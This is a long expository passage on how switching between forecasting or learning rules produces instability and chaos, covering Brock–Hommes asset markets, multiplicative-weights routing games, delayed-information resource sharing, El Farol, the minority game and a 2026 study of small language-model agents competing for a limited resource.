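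The four-type market is still a standard test case. In *Machine Learning—Assisted Calibration of Agent-Based Models*, Habtemariam and Lee (2026) tried to recover the trends and biases of two of its types from simulated prices. They used biases of 0.2 and −0.2 but set β at 1, far below the threshold of about 50. The steady state was therefore stable, and the price kept moving only because they added noise.

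### Calm and turbulent spells

Real asset prices show *volatility clustering*, meaning that large changes tend to follow large changes and small changes tend to follow small, though their direction is hard to predict. One explanation is that important news arrives in clusters. *Bifurcation Routes to Volatility Clustering under Evolutionary Learning* (Gaunersdorfer, Hommes and Wagener, 2008) showed that switching can produce the same pattern in two ways.

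They changed the model in several respects. Fundamentalists now expect a fraction v of the price's deviation from its fundamental value to remain next period, so a low v means they expect a fast correction. Trend followers take the last price and add g times its latest change. Neither rule costs anything to use. Fitness is profit minus a penalty for risk, which ranks the rules by their latest squared forecasting error. Trend followers give up their rule when the price moves far from its fundamental value, which stops bubbles from growing forever.

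At the steady state both rules are equally accurate, so half of the traders use each, whatever the value of β. Small deviations die out as long as g is between 0 and 2R (2.02 at an interest rate of 1%), but large ones may persist. If trend followers extrapolate moderately and fundamentalists expect only a slow correction, a large upward move continues until traders abandon trend following. The price then falls too slowly to settle, and traders who return to trend following push it below the fundamental value.

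The market then has two attractors, a stable steady state and a large stable cycle around it, and the starting price determines which one it reaches. With v = 0.6, Gaunersdorfer and colleagues found a quasi-periodic cycle at g = 1.6, a 16-period cycle at g = 1.7 and a strange attractor at g = 2, each alongside a stable steady state. Random shocks can move the price from one attractor to the other. Price changes are small near the steady state and large along the cycle, so volatility comes in clusters.

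The two attractors coexist near a *Chenciner bifurcation*, where the Hopf bifurcation changes type. On one side of this point, a small stable cycle grows out of the steady state as the steady state becomes unstable. On the other side, a large stable cycle exists while the steady state is still stable, and an unstable cycle lies between them. Models with two or more adjustable parameters can have such points without any special choice of equations. A higher β makes the large cycle possible at weaker trends, with g close to 1. A stability test based on small deviations would miss the danger of this large cycle, because the steady state passes the test at every β.

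The other way is *intermittency*, in which a chaotic path alternates between long quiet stretches and sudden bursts. It arises when trend followers extrapolate strongly and fundamentalists expect a fast correction, for example at g = 2.4 and v = 0.3. The steady state is then unstable, so small deviations grow. When the price has moved far enough, trend followers switch to the fundamentalist rule. This brings the price almost all the way back, so the next deviation starts small.

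Only intermittency meets the strict test for endogenous volatility, because an intermittent market would keep alternating between calm and large swings even if the shocks stopped. Without shocks, a market with two attractors would settle permanently into one or the other. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues describe their model as stylised and say it matches volatility clustering qualitatively.

### Would destabilising traders go broke?

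Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that traders who destabilise prices could not last. To push a price away from its fundamental value, they have to buy when it is too high or sell when it is too low. Better-informed traders take the other side and profit as the price returns. The destabilising traders lose their money and disappear, and the price stays near its fundamental value.

Competition doesn't eliminate the non-fundamentalists in either of Brock and Hommes's markets. In the two-type market, trend followers earn less from trading than fundamentalists, but they survive because they don't pay the fundamentalists' fee. In the three-type market at infinite β, traders who never switch earn the same on average whether they are optimists, pessimists or fundamentalists.

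Friedman was right about the losses in the four-type market, which makes it a harder test. Hommes and Wagener simulated the wealth of traders who each kept to one rule, using a β of 180 and a slightly stronger pure trend follower. Fundamentalists lost a little during bubbles but gained a lot in the crashes. Their wealth grew over time while the trend followers' wealth shrank. Trend following still survived because traders chose rules by last period's profit, and trend following earned high profits while a bubble lasted.

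This survival depends on the demand formula's assumption that a trader's wealth does not affect how many shares they buy, which Friedman would have disputed. Under this assumption, a trader who has lost nearly everything moves the price as much as one who has grown rich. The model therefore shows that a losing rule can keep attracting users, but it does not test whether the traders using it would run out of money. Hommes and Wagener note that borrowing limits may instead force out fundamentalists during a bubble, before the price returns to fundamental value.

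Hommes and Wagener also added a fifth type of trader, which used whichever of the four rules had just earned the most but returned to the fundamentalist forecast when the deviation exceeded 0.5. This type accumulated more wealth than the other four, and the price swings became somewhat smaller. Switching can therefore be profitable for traders who know the fundamental price well enough to leave a bubble early.

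Friedman's conclusion does hold under certain conditions. *Rational Animal Spirits*, by Brock and Hommes, reports that if all rules are free, fitness is profit adjusted for risk, and traders never forget past results, every bounded price path converges to the fundamental price. Fitness then depends on a rule's whole record of squared errors, so one good period during a bubble cannot make up for a long history of bad forecasts. The two-attractor markets that Gaunersdorfer and colleagues studied also had free rules and risk-adjusted fitness, but their traders judged each rule only by its latest result. Free rules and risk-adjusted fitness therefore don't guarantee stability when memory is short.

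### Longer memory and more types

Longer memory does not always help. In *Rational Animal Spirits*, Brock and Hommes also studied the two-type market with fitness equal to last period's profit plus w times the previous fitness, without any adjustment for risk. The critical β becomes

β = ((1 − w) / C) × ln(R / (g − R))

At β = 1, the market is stable without memory but becomes unstable when w exceeds 0.58. Raising w further produced cycles similar to those at high β. When w was 0.95 or more, the price returned to its fundamental value in every simulation without noise. However, the steady state was unstable, so small shocks set off new bubbles.

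Part of this effect arises because the formula sums past profits. At the steady state, the remembered fees sum to C / (1 − w), so a higher w widens the fitness gap, which has the same effect as raising β. If fitness were a weighted average instead, the gap would still be C and the critical β would remain 2.40, just as averaging left the threshold unchanged in the cobweb market. Whether memory steadies or unsettles a market therefore depends on whether fitness is a sum or an average, and on whether it accounts for risk.

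The list of available rules matters too. In the two-type market, the price always returns to its fundamental value if g is below R. If g is above 2R, steady states away from the fundamental price exist even when research is free. Real markets contain many more than four rules, but the rules' errors do not necessarily cancel. In *Evolutionary dynamics in markets with many trader types*, Brock, Hommes and Wagener (2005) studied such markets using the *large type limit*. In their model, a large number of forecasting rules are drawn at random from a fixed distribution when the market opens, and traders then switch among them. As the number of rules grows, the price equation approaches one that depends only on the distribution. If this limiting market becomes chaotic as β rises, a market with enough randomly drawn rules very probably does too.

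When the rules differ only in bias and the average bias is zero, the limiting market becomes unstable at

β = a × σ² / V

The same formula gives 37.5 for three types and 50 for four. The result depends on how widely the traders' biases vary, not on the number of types. Greater diversity of opinion therefore makes the market *less* stable. The errors of optimists and pessimists would cancel if traders kept their rules, but traders move together towards whichever rules have just been profitable, and a more diverse market has more extreme rules to move to. Extra rules could steady the price in the cobweb market because they averaged over more of its past, which extra biases don't do.

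Two other parameters in the formula can also cause instability. Traders who are less averse to risk (a lower a) or expect less of it (a lower σ²) take larger positions, which increases the profit differences between rules. A long calm period that led traders to expect less risk could therefore bring the market closer to its threshold even if β never changed, although the model keeps σ² fixed.

The evidence for chaos with many types comes from simulations. Hommes and Wagener drew rules that combined a bias with trends in the last three prices. As β / (a × σ²) rose, the steady state gave way to cycles and then, at around 1.6, to a strange attractor. *Evolutionary dynamics in financial markets with many trader types* (2001), an earlier version of the 2005 paper, reports that simple markets of this kind can also produce volatility clustering. In *Rational Animal Spirits*, where the average rule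 extrapolated recent prices, the price became chaotic as the same ratio rose, then diverged to infinity once the ratio passed 1.5. That version lacked the mechanism in Gaunersdorfer and colleagues' model that made traders abandon a trend when the price had moved too far.

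## Do the learning algorithms used by AI agents produce the same chaos?

Some learning algorithms produce the same chaos, at least in simple games. Brock and Hommes's traders mostly score a rule by its latest profit, whereas a learning algorithm usually keeps a running score for each option and shifts towards the options that score best. The commuters in the two-route model followed one such algorithm, *multiplicative weights*, which is common in machine learning and game theory. Fast learning in that model leads to cycles, and to chaos if the routes differ. The drivers overshoot because they all correct the same imbalance at once, even though nobody pays for information and neither route is harmful in itself.

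### A logit rule on total costs

Multiplicative weights gives every option a weight and picks options with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each option's weight by exp(−η × cost), where η is the learning rate and the cost is what that option cost in the round. If all weights start at 1, an option's weight is always exp(−η × its total cost so far). With two routes,

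probability of route 1 = exp(−η × total cost of route 1) / [exp(−η × total cost of route 1) + exp(−η × total cost of route 2)]

This is the logit rule, with the learning rate η in place of β and fitness equal to minus the total cost. Old payoffs keep their full weight, unlike in most versions of the cobweb and share markets. This corresponds to w = 1 in the share market's formula for memory.

The algorithm also assumes that agents find out the travel times on both routes each day, including the one they did not take. This assumption matters because Ezaki and colleagues' logit learners began to oscillate only when a daily report gave them both times.

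### From the algorithm to the route map

Suppose N drivers share two routes. The delay is γ times the number of drivers on route 1, and δ times the number on route 2. If a share x takes route 1, the delays are γNx and δN(1 − x). In a large population, the share on each route equals the probability of choosing it, so one day's update gives

x' = x exp(−ηγNx) / [x exp(−ηγNx) + (1 − x) exp(−ηδN(1 − x))]

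Dividing the top and bottom by exp(−ηγNx) leaves a single exponential, whose exponent is ηN(γx − δ(1 − x)). This equals ηN(γ + δ) × (x − δ/(γ + δ)), so

x' = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))), with a = Nη(γ + δ) and b = δ/(γ + δ)

This is the routing model that Chotibut and colleagues analysed, and b is again the share at which both delays are equal. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) gives a as the quotient Nη/(γ + δ), which must be a slip. Doubling every delay has the same effect on the weights as doubling η, but doubling both would leave the quotient unchanged. The slip does not affect the paper's theorems, which are stated in terms of a itself.

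Each step multiplies a small deviation from b by about the slope of the map at b, which is 1 − ab(1 − b). This is because a small surplus z on route 1 lowers the log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)), by a × z, which lowers x by about ab(1 − b) × z when x is near b. Small deviations shrink as long as ab(1 − b) is below 2.

For example, let γ = 1, δ = 1.5 and η = 0.1. Then a = 0.25N and b = 0.6, and the steady state becomes unstable when a passes 2/0.24, or about 8.33. That happens at N = 33.3, so instability begins at 34 drivers, not at the 209 given by the quotient. With 34 drivers, the traffic settles into a two-day cycle, with about 24 drivers on route 1 one day and 17 the next. With 50 drivers, route 1 alternates between about 48 and 12. The two-day cycle becomes unstable at around 55 drivers.

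Bielawski and colleagues proved that whenever the steady state is stable, traffic reaches it from every starting split in which both routes have some drivers. Testing small deviations is therefore enough in this game, unlike in the asset market of Gaunersdorfer and colleagues.

### How a three-day cycle proves chaos

Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, gave the first formal proof that learning can be chaotic in a congestion game. Their proof covered two agents with particular costs. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2018), in *Family of Chaotic Maps from Game Theory*, extended the result to all two-agent games of this kind in which b lies between 0 and 1 but is not 0.5. Their 2019 paper on routing games extended it to large populations.

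The proof shows that a three-day cycle exists, which implies Li–Yorke chaos. Over three days, the log-odds of a route fall by a × (the sum of its three daily shares − 3b), so the share ends below its starting value exactly when that sum is more than 3b. If b is below 0.5, the share can start between 3b − 1 and b. The route is then less busy than at equilibrium, so drivers move to it. If a is large enough, nearly all of them do, and the sum passes 3b. The share has then risen after one day but is below its starting value after three. By a known theorem, a continuous map with such a path has a three-day cycle, and therefore cycles of every length.

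The example reaches this point with 108 drivers, when a = 27. Route 2 has an equilibrium share of 0.4. If 25% of drivers start on it, 95.0% use it the next day and almost none the day after. These three shares add up to 1.2003, just over 3 × 0.4, and the following day route 2 has 24.8% of the drivers. The game is therefore Li–Yorke chaotic.

If the routes are identical, 3b − 1 equals b, so no such starting point exists. The two-day cycle that appears at a = 8 then persists however large a becomes, and Chotibut and colleagues proved that all but countably many starting splits lead to it. Nearly identical routes behave much the same over a wide range of a. At b = 0.49, the steady state becomes unstable at a = 8, but the two-day cycle remains stable until a is about 102. Agents choosing between two similar servers should therefore alternate from round to round at values of a far below those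 that produce chaos.

The 2018 paper also proved that with only two agents, the chaos requires both to start with exactly the same probabilities. From any other start, they end up on different routes and stay there, because each agent responds to the other's choices. If Ann is slightly more likely than Bob to take route 1, Bob expects more competition there than Ann does, so he moves away from it and the gap between them grows. This doesn't happen in an infinite population, because every driver faces the same traffic. In a finite crowd, drivers who allow for their own effect on the delay would still drift apart, but each driver's effect is only a small part of the total. Drivers in a real population might therefore slowly settle on different routes, which the infinite model rules out.

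### Average traffic looks normal

Chotibut and colleagues proved that the long-run average share on route 1 is exactly b at every learning rate, even when the daily traffic is chaotic. After n days, the log-odds equal their starting value minus the sum of all the daily deviations from b, multiplied by a. The share on a route never gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so the log-odds stay within fixed limits, and so does the sum. The average deviation is that sum divided by n, so it shrinks to zero as n grows.

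Neither route can stay better on average. If one did, its total advantage would keep growing until nearly everyone took it, and then it would no longer be the better route.

The drivers still lose heavily, because most of them are on whichever route is crowded. With 50 drivers in the example, each route has an average delay of 30 over the two-day cycle, which is also the delay at equilibrium. But the average driver is delayed by 46.9. A driver who always took the same route, whichever it was, would be delayed by only 30 on average, so the regret is 16.9 per day. (The earlier regret formula assumed γ + δ = 1. Here it must be multiplied by γ + δ.)

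An analysis of equilibrium alone would not reveal this loss. Economists and computer scientists often measure inefficiency by the *price of anarchy*, the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In this game it is exactly 1, because the equilibrium split also minimises the total delay. But Chotibut and colleagues showed that with identical routes and a very large a, the average cost approaches twice the minimum, the worst possible outcome.

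Multiplicative weights is known as a no-regret algorithm, but that guarantee requires the learning rate to shrink over time. If the drivers in the example use η = 0.1/√t on day t, the steady state becomes stable only when t exceeds (0.03N)². That takes 900 days with 1,000 drivers and 90,000 days, or nearly 250 years, with 10,000 drivers. Chotibut and colleagues point out that if the population also grows, the system can remain unstable forever. The long-run guarantee may therefore be little help in predicting how the system behaves while people are using it.

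### Does a larger population cause chaos?

Chotibut and colleagues describe each network as having a capacity, meaning that for any fixed learning rate, however small, the system becomes unstable once enough drivers join. The formula a = Nη(γ + δ) supports this, but only because the delay on a route depends on the *number* of drivers using it. If the delay depends on the *share* of drivers, N cancels out of the formula.

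The roads in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment worked this way, with a delay of 80 minutes times the share of drivers using the road. If those drivers used multiplicative weights, a would be 160η, and the traffic would become unstable at η = 0.05 per minute whether there were 50 drivers or 50,000.

Palaiopanos and colleagues scaled costs similarly, dividing each route's load by the number of agents to keep costs between 0 and 1. They used a learning rate of η = 10 to get a two-day cycle with two agents. At that rate, one round at the maximum cost cuts a route's weight by a factor of about 22,000. Large populations become unstable with less extreme learning. If the delays in the example are rescaled so that the largest possible delay is 1, instability begins at η = 5 for any number of drivers, and one day at the maximum delay cuts a route's weight by a factor of about 150.

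The 34 drivers in the original example were learning just as aggressively, because although their η was only 0.1, the delay on route 2 could reach 51. How aggressively agents learn depends on the learning rate multiplied by the size of the costs, just as β was meaningful only relative to the units of fitness.

The claim about population size is correct when more agents share a fixed capacity and keep responding to raw delays at the same rate. It fails if capacity grows with the population or if the software rescales delays before learning from them. The words "however small" also include unrealistic cases. At a learning rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which Chotibut and colleagues mention, identical routes with γ + δ = 1 would need about 10³¹ drivers to become unstable.

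### Agents that learn at different speeds

So far, all the drivers have been identical. A more varied population might be calmer, because its members would not all overshoot together. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* by allowing any mix of learning rates and starting probabilities.

They proved that the population settles at an equilibrium if every type of agent learns slowly enough. If the routes differ and every type learns fast enough, the system is Li–Yorke chaotic. One of their simulations had 999 types, with values of a from 6 to 42 and b = 0.3. If all the agents had been alike, the steady state would have become unstable at a value of a of about 9.5, so a few of the types were slow learners. The traffic was still erratic after 20,000 rounds.

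Variety does not help much here because all the agents respond to the same traffic. Each type's log-odds of taking route 1 fall by its own a times the total excess traffic on that route so far. This running total determines the behaviour of all 999 types, so the problem is again one-dimensional. An equilibrium is therefore stable if the average of a × x × (1 − x) over all agents is below 2, where x is each agent's own probability of taking route 1. Slow learners lower this average, as do agents who almost always take the same route. A mixture of slow and fast learners may be stable or unstable, and the chaos theorem, which requires every type to be fast, does not cover it.

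Average traffic across the whole population still converges to b, but a single type can use one route more than it would at equilibrium for as long as the swings continue. Bielawski and colleagues also found in simulations that chaotic traffic sometimes delayed drivers less than a regular cycle did, though always more than equilibrium. Chaos therefore doesn't show that the losses are especially large.

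### Learning rates that adapt

An agent could also change its own learning rate. In 2002, Bowling and Veloso proposed a rule called "Win or Learn Fast", in which agents learn faster when they are losing. The rule stabilised learning in games with two agents and two strategies, but each agent had to know an equilibrium strategy in advance. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues asked whether a similar idea would work in large populations.

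Their drivers track the average difference in delay between the two routes, weighting each day by the learning rate they used. When one route has clearly been better, they learn slowly to avoid overshooting. When the routes look equally good, they learn faster in order to explore. The chaos theorem for these drivers has three conditions:

- The routes differ, so b is not 0.5.
- The learning rate is a continuous function of the average difference and stays between fixed limits.
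- Even the lowest permitted rate is high enough, with a minimum that depends on b.

Under these conditions, the system is Li–Yorke chaotic. The learning rate changes from day to day, so the usual argument from a three-day cycle does not apply. But the average difference between the routes shrinks to zero, so the learning rate settles at a constant. In the long run, the drivers behave much like drivers with that fixed rate, and the proof uses this similarity to construct the chaotic paths.

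The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because these drivers adapt to the wrong signal. The average difference goes to zero whether traffic is calm or swinging from one route to the other. If drivers learn fastest when the routes look equal, they end up at their *highest* rate while the swings continue. Their actual regret would have warned them, since it remains large as long as traffic swings. The theorem does not rule out a rule that uses this signal to reduce the learning rate below the minimum. (Whether slower learning is worth what it costs is a separate question.)

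Adapting can even make traffic less regular. In one simulation, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues set b = 0.4 and let a settle at 26.85, which corresponds to about 107 drivers in the example with the routes relabelled. At these values, the system had both a periodic attractor and a chaotic one. Starting with 20% of drivers on route 1, the population with a fixed rate reached the periodic attractor, while the adaptive population reached the chaotic one. At other values, the traffic looked chaotic for a long time before settling into a regular cycle, so a short simulation could make the chaos look permanent.

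### Forgetting old payoffs

Discounting old costs can prevent chaos. Bielawski and colleagues studied drivers who lose a fraction σ of their accumulated score each day:

tomorrow's log-odds = (1 − σ) × today's log-odds − a(x − b)

At σ = 0 this is multiplicative weights, and at σ = 1 only yesterday's delays count. They proved that when a is large enough, the outcome depends on how different the routes are. If b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ), almost every starting split leads to a two-day cycle. If b lies outside that range and σ is less than 1, the system is Li–Yorke chaotic. To avoid chaos at high a, drivers must forget more than a third of their score each day in the example, where b = 0.6, and more than 57% at b = 0.7.

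Forgetting also lowers the value of a at which the steady state becomes unstable. Accumulated costs slow switching, because a driver with a long record in favour of one route does not abandon it after a single bad day. With identical routes, the critical value of a is 4 × (2 − σ), so it falls from 8 with full memory to 4 with none. If the drivers in the example forget half of their score each day, instability begins at 25 drivers instead of 34.

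The remaining swings can still be large, even when forgetting makes the traffic predictable. If the 108 drivers whose traffic was Li–Yorke chaotic start forgetting half of their score each day, they settle into a two-day cycle, with almost 100% of them on route 1 one day and 2% the next. Average delays are about twice those at equilibrium. The average share on route 1 is about 51% instead of 60%, so even the long-run averages are now wrong. Agents that could recognise the pattern might exploit it, but these drivers have no way to do so.

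### A different formula

A small change in the algorithm can eliminate the swings. Multiplicative weights has two common versions, which many researchers treat as interchangeable. The version described so far multiplies each weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the cost, which is the same as exp(−η × cost) when η = −ln(1 − ε). The linear version multiplies each weight by 1 − ε × cost. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that the linear version converges to an equilibrium in every congestion game if agents start with some chance of choosing each option. This holds for any number of agents, even if their learning rates differ.

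The two versions are nearly identical when ε is small but differ greatly when it is large. At the learning rate that produced the two-agent cycle, an option with a cost of 0.5 keeps about half of its weight under the linear version and less than 1% under the other.

The proof requires 1 − ε × cost to stay positive for every possible cost, which limits how fast agents can learn when costs are high. In the example with 34 drivers, ε would have to be below 1/51, about a fifth of the rate that caused instability. The exponential version would also be stable at such a low rate, so much of the linear version's advantage in a crowded system comes from this limit on the learning rate.

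### When drivers also learn about risk

Faster learning does not always mean more chaos. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) adds a rare disaster, such as a serious accident, to one of the two routes. The drivers share an estimate of the risk, and each day they move it a fraction k of the way towards the latest signal, which rises with the traffic on the risky route. They then add the estimated risk, multiplied by the severity of the disaster, to that route's cost.

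The population now has two changing quantities, the traffic and the estimate of risk, and its behaviour is more varied. In the basic game, traffic always converges to the steady state when that state is stable. Here, a stable steady state can coexist with cycles or chaos, so a population that recovers from small disturbances might not recover from a large one. At very high learning rates, chaotic traffic becomes periodic again. The long-run averages still converge to the equilibrium, but the estimated risk has shifted that equilibrium away from b.

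These findings come from numerical analysis of a deliberately simple model in which everyone holds the same belief. They show that adding one variable to the original map can make the test for small deviations unreliable and remove the link between very fast learning and chaos.

### Chaos without crowds

Researchers found chaotic learning in small games well before they studied large populations. In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed that two players learning rock-paper-scissors could behave chaotically. The players learned by *replicator dynamics*, a continuous-time counterpart of multiplicative weights in which players adjust smoothly instead of once per round. Each player keeps adjusting to an opponent who is also adjusting, and because their interests are opposed, neither has a reason to stop. Overshooting cannot explain this chaos, because the players never take a large step.

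Bielawski and colleagues contrast this with the chaos on congested routes. In the zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, play keeps returning almost exactly to earlier states, and the players' average payoffs are as good as at equilibrium, so the chaos does not harm them on average. Drivers on congested routes have closely aligned interests, since everyone gains if they spread out, but the chaos lengthens their delays.

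Games with more strategies are harder to analyse, so researchers often study a large number of randomly generated games. In 2013, Galla and Farmer examined two-player games with many strategies and random payoffs. The players used the same kind of rule as the drivers who forget old costs. According to Bielawski and colleagues, play was chaotic over a large range of parameters. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the analysis to more players and found that the range of parameters in which learning settles down shrinks to nothing as the number of players goes to infinity.

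This result gives a second reason to expect instability in large populations, one that does not depend on delays that grow with traffic. But it describes what is typical of games with random payoffs, and the payoffs in real systems have structure. Congestion, for example, gives all drivers the same incentive to spread out, and they do so if they learn slowly enough.

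## What happens when every agent tries to avoid the crowd?

When all agents try to avoid the crowd, they may spread out almost evenly, or many may keep switching together from one option to the other. The outcome depends mainly on how old their information is and how similarly they respond to it. The drivers in the routing game always knew yesterday's delays before choosing today's route. Programs that share servers or network links often have to use older reports, and the crowd may have moved by the time a report arrives.

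### Acting on old information

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg described this problem in 1988, in a model of programs competing for computing resources. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, at an average rate α, and picks whichever resource looks better. It sees how busy the resources were a time τ ago, and it misjudges each payoff by a random error with standard deviation σ. In a large population, the share f that uses resource 1 follows

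df/dt = α × [ρ(f(t − τ)) − f(t)]

where ρ is the probability that an agent chooses resource 1 when it reconsiders. As Billard (2013), in *Learning in Multi-Level Stochastic Games with Delayed Information*, summarises the results, the share can settle down, oscillate or move chaotically. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman showed in 1989 that simulations of individual agents agree with the equation.

Suppose that near the steady state, each extra percentage point of reported use lowers ρ by k points. The number k plays the role of β multiplied by the payoff gap, since it is larger when payoffs change steeply with use and smaller when agents misjudge them badly. If k is below 1, the steady state is stable however old the information is. If k is above 1, it becomes unstable once the delay exceeds

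τ = arccos(−1/k) / (α × √(k² − 1))

Agents that respond more sharply need fresher information. If agents reconsider once per unit of time on average, the limit on information delay is 1.21 time units at k = 2 and only 0.17 at k = 10, where k measures how sharply they respond. Beyond the limit, agents keep leaving a resource after it has emptied, because the latest report still shows it as busy.

Youssefmir and Huberman's *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* (1995) studied a system in which resource 1 pays 4 + 7f − 5.333f² and resource 2 pays 7 − 3(1 − f), with α = 1 and σ = 0.25. In the steady state, about 70% of the agents use resource 1 and k is about 3.4. The system is then stable only for delays up to 0.57, and most of the delays they tried were between 3 and 45. Tripling the uncertainty σ to 0.75 would bring k just below 1 and make the system stable at any delay. *Beliefs and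 Cooperation* reports the same effect among agents deciding whether to cooperate with a group, where more uncertainty or more diversity steadies them regardless of the delay.

Delay and crowd avoidance produce oscillation, but the chaos in Youssefmir and Huberman's example also depends on resource 1 becoming more attractive as its first users arrive. When the delay is long, the share of agents using resource 1 is roughly ρ applied to the share one delay earlier. If ρ always fell as reported use rose, applying it twice would give a rising function, and repeating that function would move the share steadily towards a limit. At most, the share would end up alternating between two values. In this example, however, resource 1's advantage over resource 2 grows until 37.5% of agents use it, and only then shrinks. In the long-delay limit, the share can repeat a cycle of about 50%, 97% and almost zero,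 and a three-step cycle implies Li–Yorke chaos. Nearby paths still settle into the cycle, though, as can happen in the routing game.

Billard found a similar progression with only two agents, which learned from rewards whether to work together and which action to take. In one game with a learning rate of 0.1, lasting oscillations began when information was delayed by between 100 and 150 steps. Stability depends on the learning rate multiplied by the delay, so agents that learn ten times more slowly can tolerate information that is ten times older. At much longer delays, numerical solutions showed what Billard identified as the onset of a chaotic attractor. Outside computing, Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam's *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation* describes inefficient oscillations among consumers who use delayed information to choose between competing providers.

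### Bursts around a steady state

Youssefmir and Huberman also let agents switch between strategies that differ in the age of the information they use. In one simulation, 5,000 agents chose among 100 strategies with delays from 5 to 45. Whenever an agent reconsidered, it picked each strategy with a probability equal to that strategy's share of the total payoff. *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991) had proposed rewarding successful strategies in this way to suppress chaos. The method brings the system to rest in the equations for an infinite population, but in the simulation, sudden bursts of activity kept interrupting the calm.

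A smaller version, in which 2,000 agents chose between current information and information that was 3 or 5 time units old, shows why. While the system is calm, old information is as good as new, so all three strategies perform equally well and the mix of strategies drifts at random as individual agents switch. This drift may eventually leave too many agents using old information, which makes the steady state unstable. Once the resource shares start to swing, strategies that use old information do worse. Agents then move back to fresher information, and the system becomes calm again with a different mix of strategies.

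If more than (k − 1)/(2k) of the agents use current information, the steady state is stable whatever delays the others have. In this example, that threshold is about 35%. The same expression, with s/d in place of k, gives the share of producers who must be informed for the cobweb market to be stable. Unlike the cobweb producers, these agents have no fee to save, and they drift away from current information only because it offers no advantage when the system is calm.

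When agents reconsidered their strategy at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time, bursts were more frequent but shorter than at a rate of 0.01.

In these bursts, strategy switching causes volatility without outside news. The bursts start from chance in individual choices, without which the system would stay at rest, so they are not chaos. Random fluctuations are smaller in a larger population, but the bursts still occurred with 5,000 agents. Youssefmir and Huberman suggested that the same mechanism might explain volatility clustering in share prices and exchange rates, but they did not test this against market data.

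### The El Farol bar

In the models so far, everyone reads the same reports, though perhaps with different delays. The economist Brian Arthur asked in 1994 what happens when people also interpret them differently. In his *El Farol problem*, named after a bar in Santa Fe, 100 people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if no more than 60 turn up. A forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because if they all expect a quiet night, they all go, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes.

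Each person therefore has a few rules for predicting attendance, tracks how well each has done, and acts on the best one. Johnson, Jarvis and colleagues simulated this in *Volatility and Agent Adaptability in a Self-Organizing Market* with a pool of 45 rules, such as averaging recent attendance or copying the figure from a particular past week. Average attendance stayed close to 60, and its volatility was lowest when each person had about four rules. People with only one rule cannot abandon it if it works badly. But when everyone has more rules, their collections overlap more, and more people act on the same prediction.

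If each person decided independently and went with probability 0.6, attendance would have a standard deviation of 4.9. For adaptive people with five rules each, Johnson and colleagues found that a formula giving a standard deviation of 9.8 was a fairly good rough guide, so attendance was about twice as volatile as it would be with independent decisions.

### The minority game

The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the bar problem into the *minority game* in 1997. In each round, an odd number N of agents choose side A or B, and those on the less crowded side win. Everyone sees which side won in each of the last m rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible history, and each agent receives a few tables at random, usually two. After each round, agents give a point to each of their tables that would have chosen the winning side, whether or not they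 used it. In the next round, they use their highest-scoring table.

The standard measure of volatility among N agents is σ²/N, where σ² is now the variance of the difference between the numbers of agents on the two sides. It equals 1 if every agent chooses by tossing a coin, and 10 if agents choose in groups of ten, with each group tossing one coin. Positive correlation between agents' choices also raises it. If every pair of agents has a correlation of r in their choices, and both sides are equally popular on average, σ²/N is 1 + (N − 1) × r.

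A short memory creates such groups because it leaves few distinct strategies. With m = 2 there are four histories and only 16 possible tables, so 101 agents with two tables each hold about 13 copies of each table between them. The extreme case is a game with no memory, where each table just names a side. About 25 agents then hold two tables for A, another 25 hold two for B, and 51 hold one of each. After A wins a round, A has the better score, so all 51 choose it next time and lose in a majority of 76 to 25. The scores are then level again, so these 51 agents choose at random, and in the following round they all choose whichever side won.

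Physicists call this the crowded phase. With a longer memory, there are more tables, and agents act less alike. σ²/N then falls below 1, which means the agents have learned to spread out better than they would by choosing at random. If the memory is very long, each history is so rare that past scores provide little information about it, and σ²/N returns to about 1.

Softer switching reduces volatility in the crowded phase. In 1999, the physicist Andrea Cavagna and colleagues replaced the rule that agents always use their best table with a logit rule, under which they sometimes used a worse one. This lowered volatility, and could even take it from above the coin-toss level to below it. In the game without memory, if the 51 agents with a choice follow the leading table only 60% of the time, the majority is about 56 to 45 instead of 76 to 25. The leading side still usually loses, but the swing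 is much smaller. A low β has a similar effect here to a large σ in the model with delays.

In the minority game, high volatility comes from agents that switch strategies based on recent scores and choose from similar sets of strategies. This volatility does not prove that the game is chaotic, because attendance changes by whole agents rather than by arbitrarily small amounts, and many versions of the game include random choices.

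### Seven small language models

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, applied a game of this kind to language models. (This is Neil Johnson, who also worked on the 1998 bar simulations.) Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with a capacity of between 1 and 6. If demand stayed within capacity, those who used the resource gained a point and the others lost one. If demand exceeded capacity, those who held back gained the point. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

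1. Each agent tries to use the resource with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents.
2. The agents run identical models, and each has a *disposition* that can adapt.
3. The agents run different models and have fixed dispositions.
4. The agents run different models and have dispositions that can adapt.
5. The agents also form groups with others of similar disposition.

Johnson calculated the results for the first two levels and simulated the others, with 20 random seeds of 500 rounds at each capacity. The simulated agents ran six small open models, including GPT-2, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. At capacities of 3 or less, the first level overloaded the resource least often. At 4 or more, the fourth and fifth levels did best. The curves crossed at a capacity of about half the population, as they did with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that sophistication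 harms the group when resources are scarce and helps when they are plentiful.

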